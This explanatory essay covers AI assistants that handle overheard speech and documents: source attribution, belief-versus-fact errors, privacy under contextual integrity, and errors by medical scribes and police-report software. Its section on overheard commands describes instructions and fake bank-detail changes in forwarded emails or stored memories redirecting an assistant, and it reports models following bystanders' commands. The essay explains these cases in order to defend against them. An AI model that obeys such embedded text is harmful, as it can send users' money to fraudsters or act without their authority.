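An assistant that reads documents also has to keep what it read apart from what the model learned in training. In retrieval-augmented generation, software looks up documents for the model, just as it looks up entries in memory. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) points out that an answer matching a retrieved document may not have come from it, though people naturally assume it did. If the model saw the same document in training, it can give the same answer without using the retrieved copy, and nothing in the wording shows which happened.

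The team looked for a sign of this inside the model. They tested nine models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, using 250 short Wikipedia passages for each. They treated the half from before March 2017 as seen in training and the half from after February 2018 as unseen. Each model wrote a continuation twice, once with the passage in its context window and once without. The researchers then measured how far the passage had shifted the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes at each layer) and trained a simple classifier to tell from these shifts whether a passage was seen or unseen.

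The classifier's score is its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen seen passage above a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5. The classifier scored between 0.71 and 0.95, depending on the model, while standard methods that only check how predictable a passage is to the model scored between 0.55 and 0.60. The average score hardly changed when the team removed all the measures based on the text the models wrote and kept only the internal ones.

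The classifier may be detecting the age of a passage as well as whether the model had seen it, because Llama 3.1 came out in 2024 and its training data could easily include Wikipedia text from after February 2018. The researchers checked that the signal survived when the two sets of passages covered similar topics, but passages on similar topics can still come from different years. They also stress that the method cannot identify where any single answer came from. A model that has seen a document can answer from memory, but it may not have done so in a given case.

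The blind spot matters little for most of what an assistant overhears, because no training data covers Priya's move to Leeds, but it matters more for public facts that come up in private conversations. Say Hartley is a well-known company and the minutes correctly put its head office in Sheffield. That fact may have come from Sam or from the model's training data. A program can search the transcript for Sheffield, and if Sam did say it, the transcript supports the minutes even if the model never used his words. But a month of accurate minutes is weak evidence that the model relies on the transcript, since many of those facts may also have been in its training data. A better test is whether the minutes put the head office in Derby after Sam mentions that Hartley has moved there.

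### "Sam thinks so" and "it is so"

"Sam thinks Priya is moving" can be true even if Priya is staying, because it is a claim about Sam's belief. Asking Sam what he thinks can confirm that belief, but not that Priya is moving. Models sometimes answer a question about a belief as if it were a question about the fact.

In a 2025 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and colleagues used 13,000 questions to test how well 24 models distinguish belief from knowledge and fact. Some questions took the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", to which the answer is always yes. Nature Asia's press release about the paper, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), reports that models released from May 2024 onwards were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one, and older models were 38.6% less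 likely. The models tended to correct the user instead. In Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), Zou gives the example of a user who believes that people use only 10% of their brains. When asked what fraction the user believes people use, ChatGPT explained that the idea was a myth instead of simply answering 10%.

The paper's result on other people's beliefs is more relevant to overheard remarks, and more encouraging. When the sentence began "Mary believes that", the newer models were only 1.6% less accurate on false beliefs than on true ones, compared with 15.5% for the older models.

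Later work suggests that the models can do the task but often answer a different question. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, gave ten open models the same kind of question in 18 phrasings. With "I believe", the models were 28 percentage points more accurate when the claim was true than when it was false. That gap grew to 50 points with "I vaguely remember", but with "I seriously doubt" the models were 14 points more accurate when the claim was false. The gap in favour of true claims was also large for the group of phrases that includes "I was told" and "I read online", the usual ways to pass on second-hand news.

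The models' written reasoning shows that they sometimes checked whether a claim was true when they were asked whether the user believed it. One was asked whether the user believed that Pope Urban III had called the First Crusade to free the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. It pointed out that the pope was Urban II and the rulers were Muslim, and answered no. In a sample of 9,000 answers, 43% contained this kind of fact-checking. When the claim was false, those answers were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the other answers.

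Nguyen and Salim then added one sentence telling the models that their job was to answer the question about the user's belief, not to check facts. For "believe" and similar phrases, average accuracy on false claims rose from 48% to 81%. An instruction to check facts lowered it to 37%. Without the added sentence, the models differed widely. On "I believe", Gemma 3 27B acknowledged 97% of false beliefs, while Qwen 3.5 35B acknowledged 33%, rising to 96% with the sentence.

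The improvement may overstate how well the models keep track of beliefs. Because the right answer was always yes, anything that made a model more agreeable would also have raised its score. Nguyen and Salim propose mixing in questions such as "Do I not believe X?", which would help to show whether this happened. They did not test the leading closed models, which may well do better. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) used a harder test, asking models what one character thinks another wrongly believes. Frontier models made no errors, and models trained to follow instructions generally passed from about 7 billion parameters upwards. The study used only one type of story, though, and models that pass one version of such a test have often failed when researchers reworded it.

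None of these experiments shows a model writing "Priya is moving" in a directory because Sam thought so. In them, models answer direct questions about a belief, usually just after someone has stated it, and they typically err by denying that the person holds the belief because it is false. But the same confusion would damage a record. If a model deciding what to save from the meeting considers only whether Priya is moving, it will save the move if that seems plausible and drop it if it doesn't, and in both cases the record will omit that Sam said it. The model also learned nothing about Priya's plans in training, so it has little to check the claim against and would easily save a plausible rumour as fact.

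Without a record that the claim came from Sam, the assistant has no entry under his name to correct if he says in April that he was wrong about Priya. It also loses track of his belief, which may explain something, such as why he gave away her desk, even if he was wrong from the start. Memory systems designed for a single user are more likely to lose the source because, as Yang and colleagues explain, they use a person's identity only to decide whose store a fact goes into. If the assistant belongs to Lee, Sam's remark may end up in Lee's store, where it looks like something Lee said.

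### Attaching the source on arrival

People have to infer where their memories came from because nothing labelled them at the time. An assistant has to do this only if its designers fail to record the source. When a sentence arrives, the software around the model can usually identify whether it came from a microphone, a mailbox, a file or the model itself, and often who was speaking or writing. It can attach that information straight away and keep it in a separate field that the model cannot rewrite, as *SpeakerMem-R1* does by saving each message with its speaker, time and channel before any language model processes it. Checking the log, which records who produced each word, then answers the question that most of Ranjan and colleagues' models failed.

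Speaker labels also help models reason about a conversation. *M3-SLU* (2025), a test of how well models follow recordings with several speakers, found that models were better at understanding what people said than at identifying who said it. With accurate transcripts and speaker labels, language models did almost as well as with a perfect transcript. But if the labelling software mistakes Lee for Sam, every later entry will repeat the mistake and still look precise.

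Labelling is harder once the model starts to write. Suppose it produces the sentence "Priya, who runs the Hartley account, is moving to Leeds." The log lists the model as the writer, but the sentence combines Sam's remark that Priya is moving with the model's guess that she runs the account. The model should split the sentence into two claims while it still has the transcript, and cite the turn that supports each one. A program can check that the cited turn exists and contains Sam's words. If the model cannot find a turn where someone said that Priya runs the Hartley account, it should record that claim as inferred. Judging whether Sam is right should be a separate step, because models asked to report what someone thinks readily answer whether that person is right instead.

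Leaving the question for the people involved to answer later is no safer. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2026), Zindulka, Goller and colleagues had 184 people come up with ideas and write a sentence about each, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, participants had to say where each idea and sentence had come from. They did worst when they and the chatbot had each done part of the work. If the chatbot had supplied the idea and the person had written the sentence, the odds of correctly naming the idea's source were 95% lower than if the person had done both. Participants also overestimated how well they had done. Someone who edits an assistant's minutes is sharing the work in a similar way, and a week later may sincerely remember hearing Sam say something that the assistant made up.

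## What overheard words permit: information, instructions and privacy

Even when the assistant knows that a claim came from Sam, it must still decide three things: whether the claim is true, whether the words give it a valid instruction, and whether it may keep the information or pass it on. The answers can differ for a single remark. If Sam tells Lee, "Someone should cancel Priya's hotel in Leeds," he may be right that she no longer needs it, but he has not asked the assistant to cancel anything. If Lee tells the assistant to send Priya's laptop to Leeds, that is a valid instruction even if Priya works somewhere else. If Sam mentions that Priya is ill, he may be right, but it might still be wrong for the assistant to record it.

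### Overheard commands

Instructions and information both reach a language model as text. Suppose Lee forwards a mail thread and asks for a summary, and in one message someone asks a colleague to "please delete the old price list". The assistant should include the request in its summary, because it is a fact about the thread, but it should not delete the list.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, handles this by ranking instructions according to who gave them. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's, then defaults that the context can override. Quoted text, images, tool outputs and the model's own earlier messages have no authority, so a model should ignore any instructions it finds there unless someone with authority has delegated it to them, as Lee would by saying, "Do whatever Sam asks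 for in this thread." OpenAI revised the document in October 2026. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the revision with an earlier version in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) lists three principals, the parties whose instructions Claude should weigh: Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the users. Someone who wrote an email in a forwarded thread is none of these, so Claude can use information from the email without having to follow its instructions.

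These rules depend on the surrounding software. Under the 2025 *Model Spec*, any instruction in unquoted plain text in a user's message is a candidate for the model to follow. A program that pastes a meeting transcript straight into Lee's message therefore gives instructions from anyone at the meeting the same authority as Lee's own. Developers can prevent this by marking the transcript as quotation or delivering it as a tool's output. This works only if the model respects the marking, and in tests by Zhang and colleagues, models without special training rarely stayed silent when a bystander gave a command.

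Memory can also turn a remark into an instruction. If Sam tells Lee, "You should always copy me in on invoices," and the assistant stores "Copy Sam in on invoices", then in a later session it cannot tell that line from a request by Lee. The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec addresses part of this problem. According to the German trade site KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), it asks models to distinguish what the user said from what the models inferred, and never to let a preference inferred from context override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. But if Lee has never given an instruction about invoices, there is nothing to override, and the assistant will follow the stored line. It can avoid this by storing "Sam asked Lee to copy him in" instead.

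Even a real instruction may not settle a later case. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), in *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定*, describes an example from the new version of the Model Spec. A user who once asked the model to stop them ordering sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. OpenAI counts both ordering it at once and flatly refusing as violations, and wants the model to ask whether this is a deliberate exception. If Lee had only told Sam, "I must stop ordering cake," the assistant would have even less reason to interfere, because Lee never asked it to. A passage that Mowshowitz quotes warns models against treating a prediction of what a user might decide as a decision the user has made, and an assistant that listens to Lee all day will easily make such predictions.

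### "The supplier's account has changed"

A statement can lead to an action without containing a command. Suppose Lee's assistant pays invoices when they fall due, and it reads this in a mail thread: "Our bank account has changed. The new details are below." The message contains no instruction for the assistant to refuse, but if the assistant believes it, it will follow Lee's standing instruction to pay the supplier and send the money to the new account. Fraudsters who pose as suppliers send messages like this because the payment is already authorized and they only need to change the account number.

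The assistant should hold the payment and ask, since checking usually takes a day or two and paying a fraudster could lose the money for good. Following the literal instruction is also risky. Lee wants the supplier to receive the money, and if the change is real, the old account may be closed. A payment to it would then probably be returned, causing a delay.

OpenAI's example leads to the same answer. KIberblick reports that if the bank details have changed, an agent that pays bills automatically should ask before paying. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI also requires explicit and specific permission for side effects that burden the user well beyond what the request implies. Users can waive this requirement, because OpenAI moved it from the highest level of authority to the level of user defaults.

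The wording of the question also matters. Lee could easily say yes to "Shall I pay the supplier's new account?" without checking. It is better to tell Lee that an email in the thread gives new bank details, that nobody has confirmed them, and that Lee should ring the supplier on the number already on file, since a number in the email would reach whoever wrote it. The assistant should also leave the supplier database alone until then, because changing the entry now would make next month's payment look routine. The email is a good enough reason to stop the payment, but a poor reason to send it to the new account. The assistant should separately work out how likely the new details must be to be correct before it changes the record.

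Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to help with difficult cases, and the bank account is arguably one of them. In a less obvious case, Sam remarks that the supplier's warehouse now closes at four, and the assistant has booked a collection for half past four. Moving the booking takes little effort and is easy to undo, and a question might be nearly as much trouble for Lee as a mistake. OpenAI lets its models state an assumption instead of asking, so the assistant could move the collection to three and tell Lee that Sam's remark was the reason. It still has no reason to enter new opening hours in the supplier database, where nobody would see the assumption.

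### Contextual integrity

Whether the assistant may keep a fact depends on privacy norms, not on truth or authority. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, proposed an influential account of these norms in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) summarises her idea of privacy as the appropriate flow of information given people's roles, their purposes and the norms that apply, with no single line between public and private. A doctor who tells a specialist about a patient's depression respects the norms of medicine, but telling the patient's employer the same true fact would break them.

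The theory describes a flow of information by five features: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it passes, such as in confidence. When Sam speaks to Lee, information about Priya's job passes from Sam to Lee as office talk. If the assistant copies it into the staff directory, the information is still about Priya's job, but the assistant is now the sender, the whole company receives it, and the terms are those of an official notice. If Priya has not told her team yet, the entry is a breach even if it is accurate. Asking Sam to confirm the move would not help, because he may know about it and still have no right to announce it.

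OpenAI adopted contextual integrity by name in the October 2026 revision. KIberblick explains that information suitable for a private answer may be out of place in an email, a Slack message or a document. In OpenAI's example, a user tells ChatGPT that she is pregnant and, in a later conversation, asks it to write to her colleagues about a change of restaurant. ChatGPT must not mention the pregnancy in that message. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) also describes this example.

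The revision also covers how models handle sensitive guesses. They should not use or mention context "merely because it is available", and when something is sensitive or unclear, they should ask or state their assumption instead of deciding silently. They should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference, or claim without grounds that they have saved or deleted something. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not fully meet these aims, which concern the user's own context much more than the people the user talks about. KIberblick advises teams to set their own rules for what goes into memory and to keep other people's personal data out of it.

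### Whether assistants respect the setting

Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues built CIMemories (2025), a test of whether models with a memory respect contextual integrity. *Privacy Collapse* (2026), a later study that reuses the test, describes how it works. The researchers place an invented user's detailed profile in the model's memory, then give the model a task such as applying for a bank loan or writing to a landlord. Each personal detail is labeled as appropriate or inappropriate to share for each task. Medical history, for instance, does not belong in a loan application. A fixed list of secret topics would not produce the right answers, because a detail can be necessary for one recipient and inappropriate for another.

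*Mitigating Over-Personalization* found that leading models, now about a year old, violated the norms for up to 69% of the details tested. General progress may not remove the problem, because *Privacy Collapse* found that further training for ordinary purposes can make models less able to tell necessary details from inappropriate ones. A model trained to be more helpful might, for example, bring up an inheritance dispute in a visa application. Developers who train an assistant to make better use of what it overhears could cause the same damage if they don't test for it.

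Some researchers object to how such tests use Nissenbaum's theory. *Position: Contextual Integrity Washing for Language Models* (2025) argues that much of the work on language models uses the theory's name but departs from its core principles. It also stresses that small changes to the prompt change models' answers, which makes a score from a single wording unreliable. Another problem is that the labels assume one right answer, while workplaces differ in, for example, whether people discuss their hospital appointments over lunch.

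CIMemories doesn't test the first step in handling overheard facts, which is deciding whether to store them. The details are already in memory when the test begins, so it measures only what the assistant reveals. The profile also belongs to the user, who might be able to view and delete entries. If Lee's assistant stores something about Priya, she can't do this and may not know that the entry exists.

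Developers can handle some of this in software instead of relying on the model's judgement. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) proposes a boundary, usable with any model, that stops memories from one audience leaking to another. A model cannot reveal information that the software never puts in its context window. To apply such a boundary, the software has to record who was present when each fact came up.

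### The case for an assistant that notices things

People employ assistants partly to notice things. If Lee's assistant reads in an email thread that a client's flight has been cancelled, Lee will want to know, even if the email wasn't addressed to the assistant. An assistant that used only what people told it directly would make Lee repeat things it had just heard. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The company also sells agents designed for this. Its *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents that work across a user's connected apps and "keep looking for ways to help".

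Strict privacy rules can also fail the people they protect. Taken literally, the advice to keep other people's personal data out of memory would stop the assistant from remembering that Priya runs the Hartley account, which she probably wants colleagues to know.

This is a strong argument for noticing overheard facts but a weaker one for recording them. When the assistant tells Lee about the flight, it tells someone who could have read the email anyway and can check it. A directory entry reaches people who were not part of the conversation. The comparison with a human secretary also supports restraint, since employers value secretaries' discretion as well as their alertness. OpenAI's dots have limits of this kind, because users decide what the agents may do on their own and a separate check runs before they act. It is less clear whether that check would catch a quiet addition to the agent's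 memory.

### An illness, a pregnancy and a resignation

An assistant can use an overheard fact once, mention it to someone or store it. Suppose Sam tells Lee on a call that Priya has hospital treatment on Thursdays, and Lee then asks the assistant to arrange a meeting with her. The assistant can suggest Wednesday, since Lee already knows why. The invitation also goes to six other people, so it should not give the reason. The assistant should not record the treatment in the directory either. Even if the entry said only "Priya is unavailable on Thursdays", colleagues might guess the reason, and the entry could remain long after the treatment ends. Priya can block out the time in her own calendar if she wants people to know she is unavailable.

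However, an assistant can sometimes use health information it overhears. If an assistant ordering lunch hears Sam mention that a visitor has a severe nut allergy, it should tell the caterer that one guest has the allergy. It needn't give the visitor's name or keep a record afterwards, and hardly anyone would call this a breach of privacy.

The pregnancy case shows that an assistant can reveal a fact by using it. Priya tells Lee that she is pregnant and has not told the team, and Lee asks the assistant to choose a restaurant for the team dinner. The assistant might avoid a sushi bar without saying why, but if it recommends a place to the team for its cooked fish and alcohol-free drinks, someone may work out that Priya is pregnant. If Sam then asks why the assistant changed the restaurant, two of OpenAI's aims for its models conflict: answering questions about their use of context fully and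 accurately, and respecting the setting in which they learned something. A model can do both when a single user asks about their own information. An assistant that several people share can avoid the conflict by not using the pregnancy in any choice the others will see, and by letting Lee, who knows about it, pick the restaurant. It also should not store the due date, because a cheerful reminder months later would be cruel if the pregnancy had ended early.

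An overheard resignation is the hardest of these cases because the user would benefit from knowing about it. Suppose a meeting has ended and Lee has left, but the recording is still running when Priya tells Sam that she will resign on Friday. She is describing her own plans, so there is little doubt that she means it. Lee, who manages her, then asks the assistant to plan next year's staffing for the Hartley account. The assistant should write the plan it would have written without hearing her, because Priya confided in Sam, is entitled to tell her manager herself, and may still change her mind. It can recommend a deputy for Priya only if it would recommend one for anyone running an account that size.

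If Lee asks directly whether Priya has said anything about leaving, the assistant must not lie. It can reply that it doesn't report conversations Lee was not part of, but it has to give that reply every time, even when there is nothing to report. Otherwise, Lee could infer from the refusal that Priya had said something. It would be simpler for the software to stop listening when the meeting ends and delete anything it picked up afterwards. If Priya does resign, the personnel department can take her leaving date from her letter.

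## Errors in patient notes and police reports written by listening software

A doctor who switches on a medical scribe has asked it to write a note, which settles most of the questions about permission that an office assistant faces, but the note may still be wrong. Researchers have checked such notes more closely than any other lasting record that AI writes from speech. A smaller body of work covers software that drafts police reports from body-camera recordings. Strictly speaking, a scribe overhears a television in the room but not what the patient tells the doctor, because the doctor has given it the whole conversation to record. In both cases, the software has to work out from other people's talk who said what and what they meant, and an assistant in a meeting could make the same mistakes.

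### From the consulting room to the chart

An ambient scribe is a program that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. The doctor starts recording when the visit begins. Speech-recognition software transcribes the audio, usually labelling each speaker. A language model then rewrites the transcript as a note, following a template with headings such as history, examination, diagnosis and plan. The doctor reads, corrects and signs the draft, which then goes into the patient's chart, where other doctors will rely on it.

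In dictation, the doctor chooses every sentence of the note, but an AI scribe has to select them from a conversation that also contains small talk, questions, second thoughts and remarks about relatives. A sentence can also change meaning when the software puts it under a heading. "It's red and a bit raised" is a patient's description of a rash, but under "Examination" it reads as something the doctor saw.

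### What three commercial scribes got wrong

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which they call A, B and C. In 57 of the consultations, British family doctors saw actors playing patients. Another 45 came from a collection of American clinic visits. The team wrote the other 40, and in 30 of those it planted details that scribes tend to mishandle. Scribes B and C listened to replayed audio. Scribe A received the transcripts and wrote two notes for each, in different formats. The three scribes produced 565 notes in total.

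A language model searched every note twelve times, eleven times for a particular kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Two models from different companies then checked each of these against the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject any they could justify rejecting. A third model settled disagreements. This left 618 findings in 177 notes, or 31.3% of all notes. Many of the findings describe the same mistake, and the team's main estimate is about 265 distinct errors.

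The planted details did not inflate the result. Scribes made verified errors in 43.4% of the notes on the British consultations, but in only 18.3% of the notes on consultations with planted details. A physician on the team, who did not know which findings had been verified, upheld 20 of a sample of 21, and a clinician outside the study upheld 12 of 12.

The largest group of findings (111) concerned allergies and medicines. One patient took ibuprofen for menstrual cramps, and Scribe C listed nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible on the recording, and Scribe B noted an allergy to aspirin. A doctor who believed that entry might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

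Another 93 findings were invented details of identity. A patient who gave his name as John Smith became "a 32-year-old woman", and one whose name was inaudible became "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. The scribes had no patient records, whereas a hospital's own system might have filled in the name and sex. The hospital's system would also have had the date of the visit, which the scribes lacked when they turned "yesterday" into a calendar date. Excluding the invented identities and dates, the share of notes with a verified error falls to 24.8%.

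Scribes B and C also recorded physical examinations that could not have happened, because the consultations were by telephone. On one call, the doctor said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't. The note still had an examination section describing the rash. Fox and colleagues found 42 such errors, about 13 of them distinct, in ten consultations. They don't know how many of the other consultations were by telephone, so they give no rate.

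One group of errors did not fit any category in the published schemes. A doctor proposed a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still, then immediately apologised and chose a wrist brace instead. Scribe A recorded "Thumb spica applied", and Scribe B made a similar mistake. All 11 findings of this kind come from that one consultation, so they show that scribes can miss a retraction but not how often they do. An assistant that recorded Priya's move to Leeds after Sam had said it fell through would make the same error.

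### How the reviewer's instructions change the error rate

Fox and colleagues then had the stricter of their two reviewing models judge the 1,295 proposed errors in 115 of the notes again, with the same evidence and settings but a new instruction. The original instruction was to reject a proposed error whenever the model could defend doing so or was in doubt. The new one was to keep an error if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

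The model upheld 9.3% of the proposed errors under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one, which raised the share of notes with at least one upheld error from 27.8% to 96.5%. The choice of model had a smaller effect. Under the strict instruction, the other company's model found errors in 54.8% of the same notes.

A claim that a scribe makes errors in a third of its notes, or in 5% of them, is hard to interpret without knowing what the reviewers counted as an error. A vendor can truthfully publish a low figure by counting only serious mistakes. Fox and colleagues give the example of a company that advertised capturing 90.2% of the relevant information, but counted a missing item only if it was major or critical. A hospital that wants to compare products should have one reviewer check them all on the same consultations. Even then, the ranking may depend on the standard used,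 since Scribes B and C swapped places when the instruction changed.

Fox and colleagues say that neither figure is the true rate. The two clinicians leaned towards the lenient standard, and judged all 13 rejected errors that the team slipped into their samples to be genuine. But they also accepted nearly everything else they saw, so they may have tended to agree with whatever was flagged. The lenient question is closer to the one a doctor should ask before signing, although it also catches layout faults that would mislead nobody.

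The strict instruction also affected which kinds of error the reviewers upheld. They upheld 32.2% of the proposed errors about doses and measurements, which they could check against a number in the transcript. They upheld only 4.5% of the alleged errors in which a scribe wrote a plan or possibility as something done or definite, because a scribe's wording is easier to defend when the dispute is about how firm a plan was. An assistant would make this kind of error if it recorded Priya's move as settled, and the headline figure probably understates this kind more than any other.

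### Why other studies report different rates

Three other evaluations appeared in the spring of 2026. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor et al., 2026) reports a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which doctors rated drafts of their own notes. Researchers at the Veterans Health Administration, which provides health care for US veterans, compared scribes with human note-takers in a study in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. The press release *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (UW Medicine, 2026) summarises that study. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (Auditor General of Ontario, 2026) examines the tests that a provincial agency ran before approving 20 scribe vendors.

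| Study | Notes | Who judged them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | 565 notes by three scribes | Language models, using the transcripts | Verified errors in 31.3% of notes |
| Taylor and colleagues | 356 notes on real visits | The doctor who had seen the patient | Omissions in 18% of notes, made-up content in 11.5% |
| Veterans Health Administration | Notes on five staged visits by 11 scribes and 18 clinicians | 30 raters who did not know who wrote which | Human notes scored higher on all five visits |
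| Auditor General of Ontario | Notes on two staged visits from each of 20 vendors | Medical professionals | Wrong drug from 12 vendors, made-up content from nine |

Ontario's figures look the worst partly because they count vendors instead of notes. A scribe with a one-in-three chance of an error in each note would have a 56% chance of at least one error in two notes. Studies that count sentences make errors look rarer. Fox and colleagues mention one in which 50 doctors found made-up content in 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written notes. At that rate, if such errors were independent of one another, 36% of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one.

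The studies also differed in what they checked the notes against. The doctors at Davis had no transcript to compare with their notes and typically rated them about four hours after the visit, so they could miss an error about something they had forgotten. They had also volunteered for the pilot, and may have liked the product more than their colleagues would. But they counted as an omission any missing point they would have written themselves, including points that a reader of the transcript might think too minor. About a third of their notes fell short of the top quality score, close to the 31.3% that Fox and colleagues found, but the similarity means little because a change of instruction can move the second figure to 96.5%.

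In 19 of the 356 notes (5.3%) that Taylor and colleagues studied, doctors found an error they thought could do serious harm if uncorrected, such as a statement that the patient had diabetes. Most of the other errors were mild. In one, for example, the scribe attributed the doctor's comment about side effects to the patient.

Recording conditions also matter. In the veterans' study, two of the five visits included accented speech, one had background noise, and in one the doctor and patient wore masks, according to NEJM Clinician. The Hospitalist reports that the AI scribes struggled most with the noise and the masks. *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (epocrates, 2026) reports that AI notes scored as much as 23 points lower than human notes on a 50-point scale.

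The veterans' study is the only one of the four that compares scribes with people, and a clinic needs that comparison before it replaces one with the other. But its scale measures organisation and usefulness as well as accuracy, so a low score does not necessarily mean a false note. Fox and colleagues also cite an older study in which pairs of ratings of the same emergency-department notes on this scale hardly agreed. The clinicians in the veterans' study also wrote from recordings, not from memory as a doctor does at the end of a busy morning.

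Ontario's tests give the least precise error rate but show most clearly how faulty products reach doctors. Of the 20 vendors, 17 left out key details of the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes. Accuracy made up 4% of the score the agency used to choose vendors, while a presence in Ontario made up 30%. A vendor could score zero for accuracy and still be approved. Vendors also produced their notes without the evaluators watching, so they could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*, the minister responsible replied that the errors arose in testing, not in use with patients. That is true, but the vendors that made those errors still passed the test.

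### The officer who turned into a frog

In late October 2025, Parker Sever, the police chief of Heber City, Utah, told his city council about a draft police report in which an officer turned into a frog. The draft also included a magic book that granted wishes. In The Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025), Sever says he heard about it from his son-in-law, who works for the police in West Jordan, also in Utah. That department had begun using software that writes reports from body-camera recordings, and a Harry Potter film had been on television in the background.

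Other news reports set the incident in Heber City itself and name the film as Disney's *The Princess and the Frog*. Some identify the software as Draft One, made by the police-equipment company Axon, but the Park Record does not name the product that West Jordan used. Heber City was testing both Draft One and a rival, Code Four, at the time, which may explain the conflicting accounts. All of them agree that the software wrote a film's soundtrack into a police report as something that happened at the scene.

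The error was harmless because nobody could believe it. If the television had been showing a crime drama, the same mistake could have put a threat or a gun into the report. *From Weapons to Events* (2026) tested experimental systems on police body-camera video and found that 13.6% to 29.5% of the events they reported, depending on the model, were unsupported by the evidence. The systems also attributed 27.7% to 47.6% of utterances to the wrong speaker. In an arrest report, that kind of mistake could attribute a bystander's insult to the suspect.

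### Five causes of error

The software had probably picked up the film's words correctly, so a better microphone would not have prevented the frog error. Most of the errors in these studies have one of five causes, and different causes need different remedies.

The software can transcribe speech incorrectly. Scribe C turned Cetraben, a skin cream, into cetirizine, an allergy tablet with a similar name, and Scribe B turned a blood-sugar reading of about 7.7% into 7.0%. Transcription errors probably also explain some of the wrong drugs in Ontario's tests. Scribe A worked from transcripts, so it could not make this kind of error, which is one reason Fox and colleagues decline to rank the three products.

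The software can also record a fact correctly but attribute it to the wrong person. Scribe C recorded a grandmother's cancer as the mother's, and a scribe at Davis listed a spouse's anxiety medicine as the patient's. Fox and colleagues class the telephone examinations as additions, but they are partly misattributions too, because much of what the scribes wrote under "Examination" was the patient's own account, presented as the doctor's observation.

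A third cause is misreading the speech act, meaning what a speaker is doing with the words, such as asking or proposing. One doctor said that an ECG, a heart tracing, still had to be arranged, and the note recorded it as done that day. Another offered a choice between two antibiotics, and the note listed both as prescribed. When a doctor asked whether a previous doctor had explained the risks of aspirin, Scribe C recorded that the patient had received that advice in this consultation. The thumb spica and frog errors also belong here, because the doctor had withdrawn the proposal for the spica and the frog was fictional.

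An unsupported inference is something the software adds that nobody said. Examples include the invented names, the blood tests that nobody in Ontario's recordings had ordered, and the statement "no masses found" when nobody had discussed masses. ChatGPT does something similar when it stores a question about a cough in its memory as a lasting trait.

Omissions are facts left out of the note, such as the patient's allergy status or a diagnosis the doctor stated aloud. They made up 54% to 86% of all errors in the earlier studies that Fox and colleagues review, compared with 23.1% in their own. Much of that gap could come from the strict instruction, under which the reviewers upheld 6.1% of proposed omissions and 24.6% of proposed fabrications. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, the reviewers had rejected ten because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. A doctor who looked for such a fact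 under the right heading might still have missed it.

Some errors have two causes. The scribe recorded a false aspirin allergy because an answer was inaudible and it filled in the missing answer. The note would have been accurate if it had marked the answer as inaudible.

A program that checks whether the words in a note also occur in the transcript would catch "Gemzar" and many other invented details. It would not flag the thumb spica, because the doctor did say those words, and it would not flag the frog either. To find omissions, it would have to list the facts in the transcript and look for each one in the note. Fox and colleagues describe tests from a companion paper in which language models reviewing notes were good at spotting added or altered content but close to chance at noticing omissions. The best method caught 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the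 sound ones.

### Whether a signature catches the errors

The usual reply to concerns about these errors is that a person checks every record before it counts. Ontario's minister told reporters that doctors make the final decisions (CP24, 2026). The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, calls the inaccuracies in Ontario's tests a manageable risk as long as buyers are disciplined and people review the notes. Fox and colleagues explain that the law in Great Britain does not treat a scribe that summarises a consultation as a medical device, because a clinician reviews what it writes.

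The reply has some merit. The doctor or officer was there, knows things that the recording doesn't contain, and can correct an error in seconds. They would catch an absurd error, such as a report about a frog, but are much less likely to notice a plausible one, such as a calendar date that the patient never gave. Omissions are even harder to notice because nothing on the page draws attention to them.

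It is unclear how often doctors miss such errors. Fox and colleagues could not measure this because they examined drafts before anyone had signed them. Taylor and colleagues had editing data for 960 notes, and doctors had signed 14.9% of them unchanged. Some of those notes may have had no errors. But some doctors changed an average of 2% of the words and others more than two-thirds, and differences between the drafts are unlikely to fully explain that gap. Ontario's auditor recommends that the software require doctors to confirm that they have reviewed each note. This would establish who was responsible, but doctors could still confirm a note without reading it.

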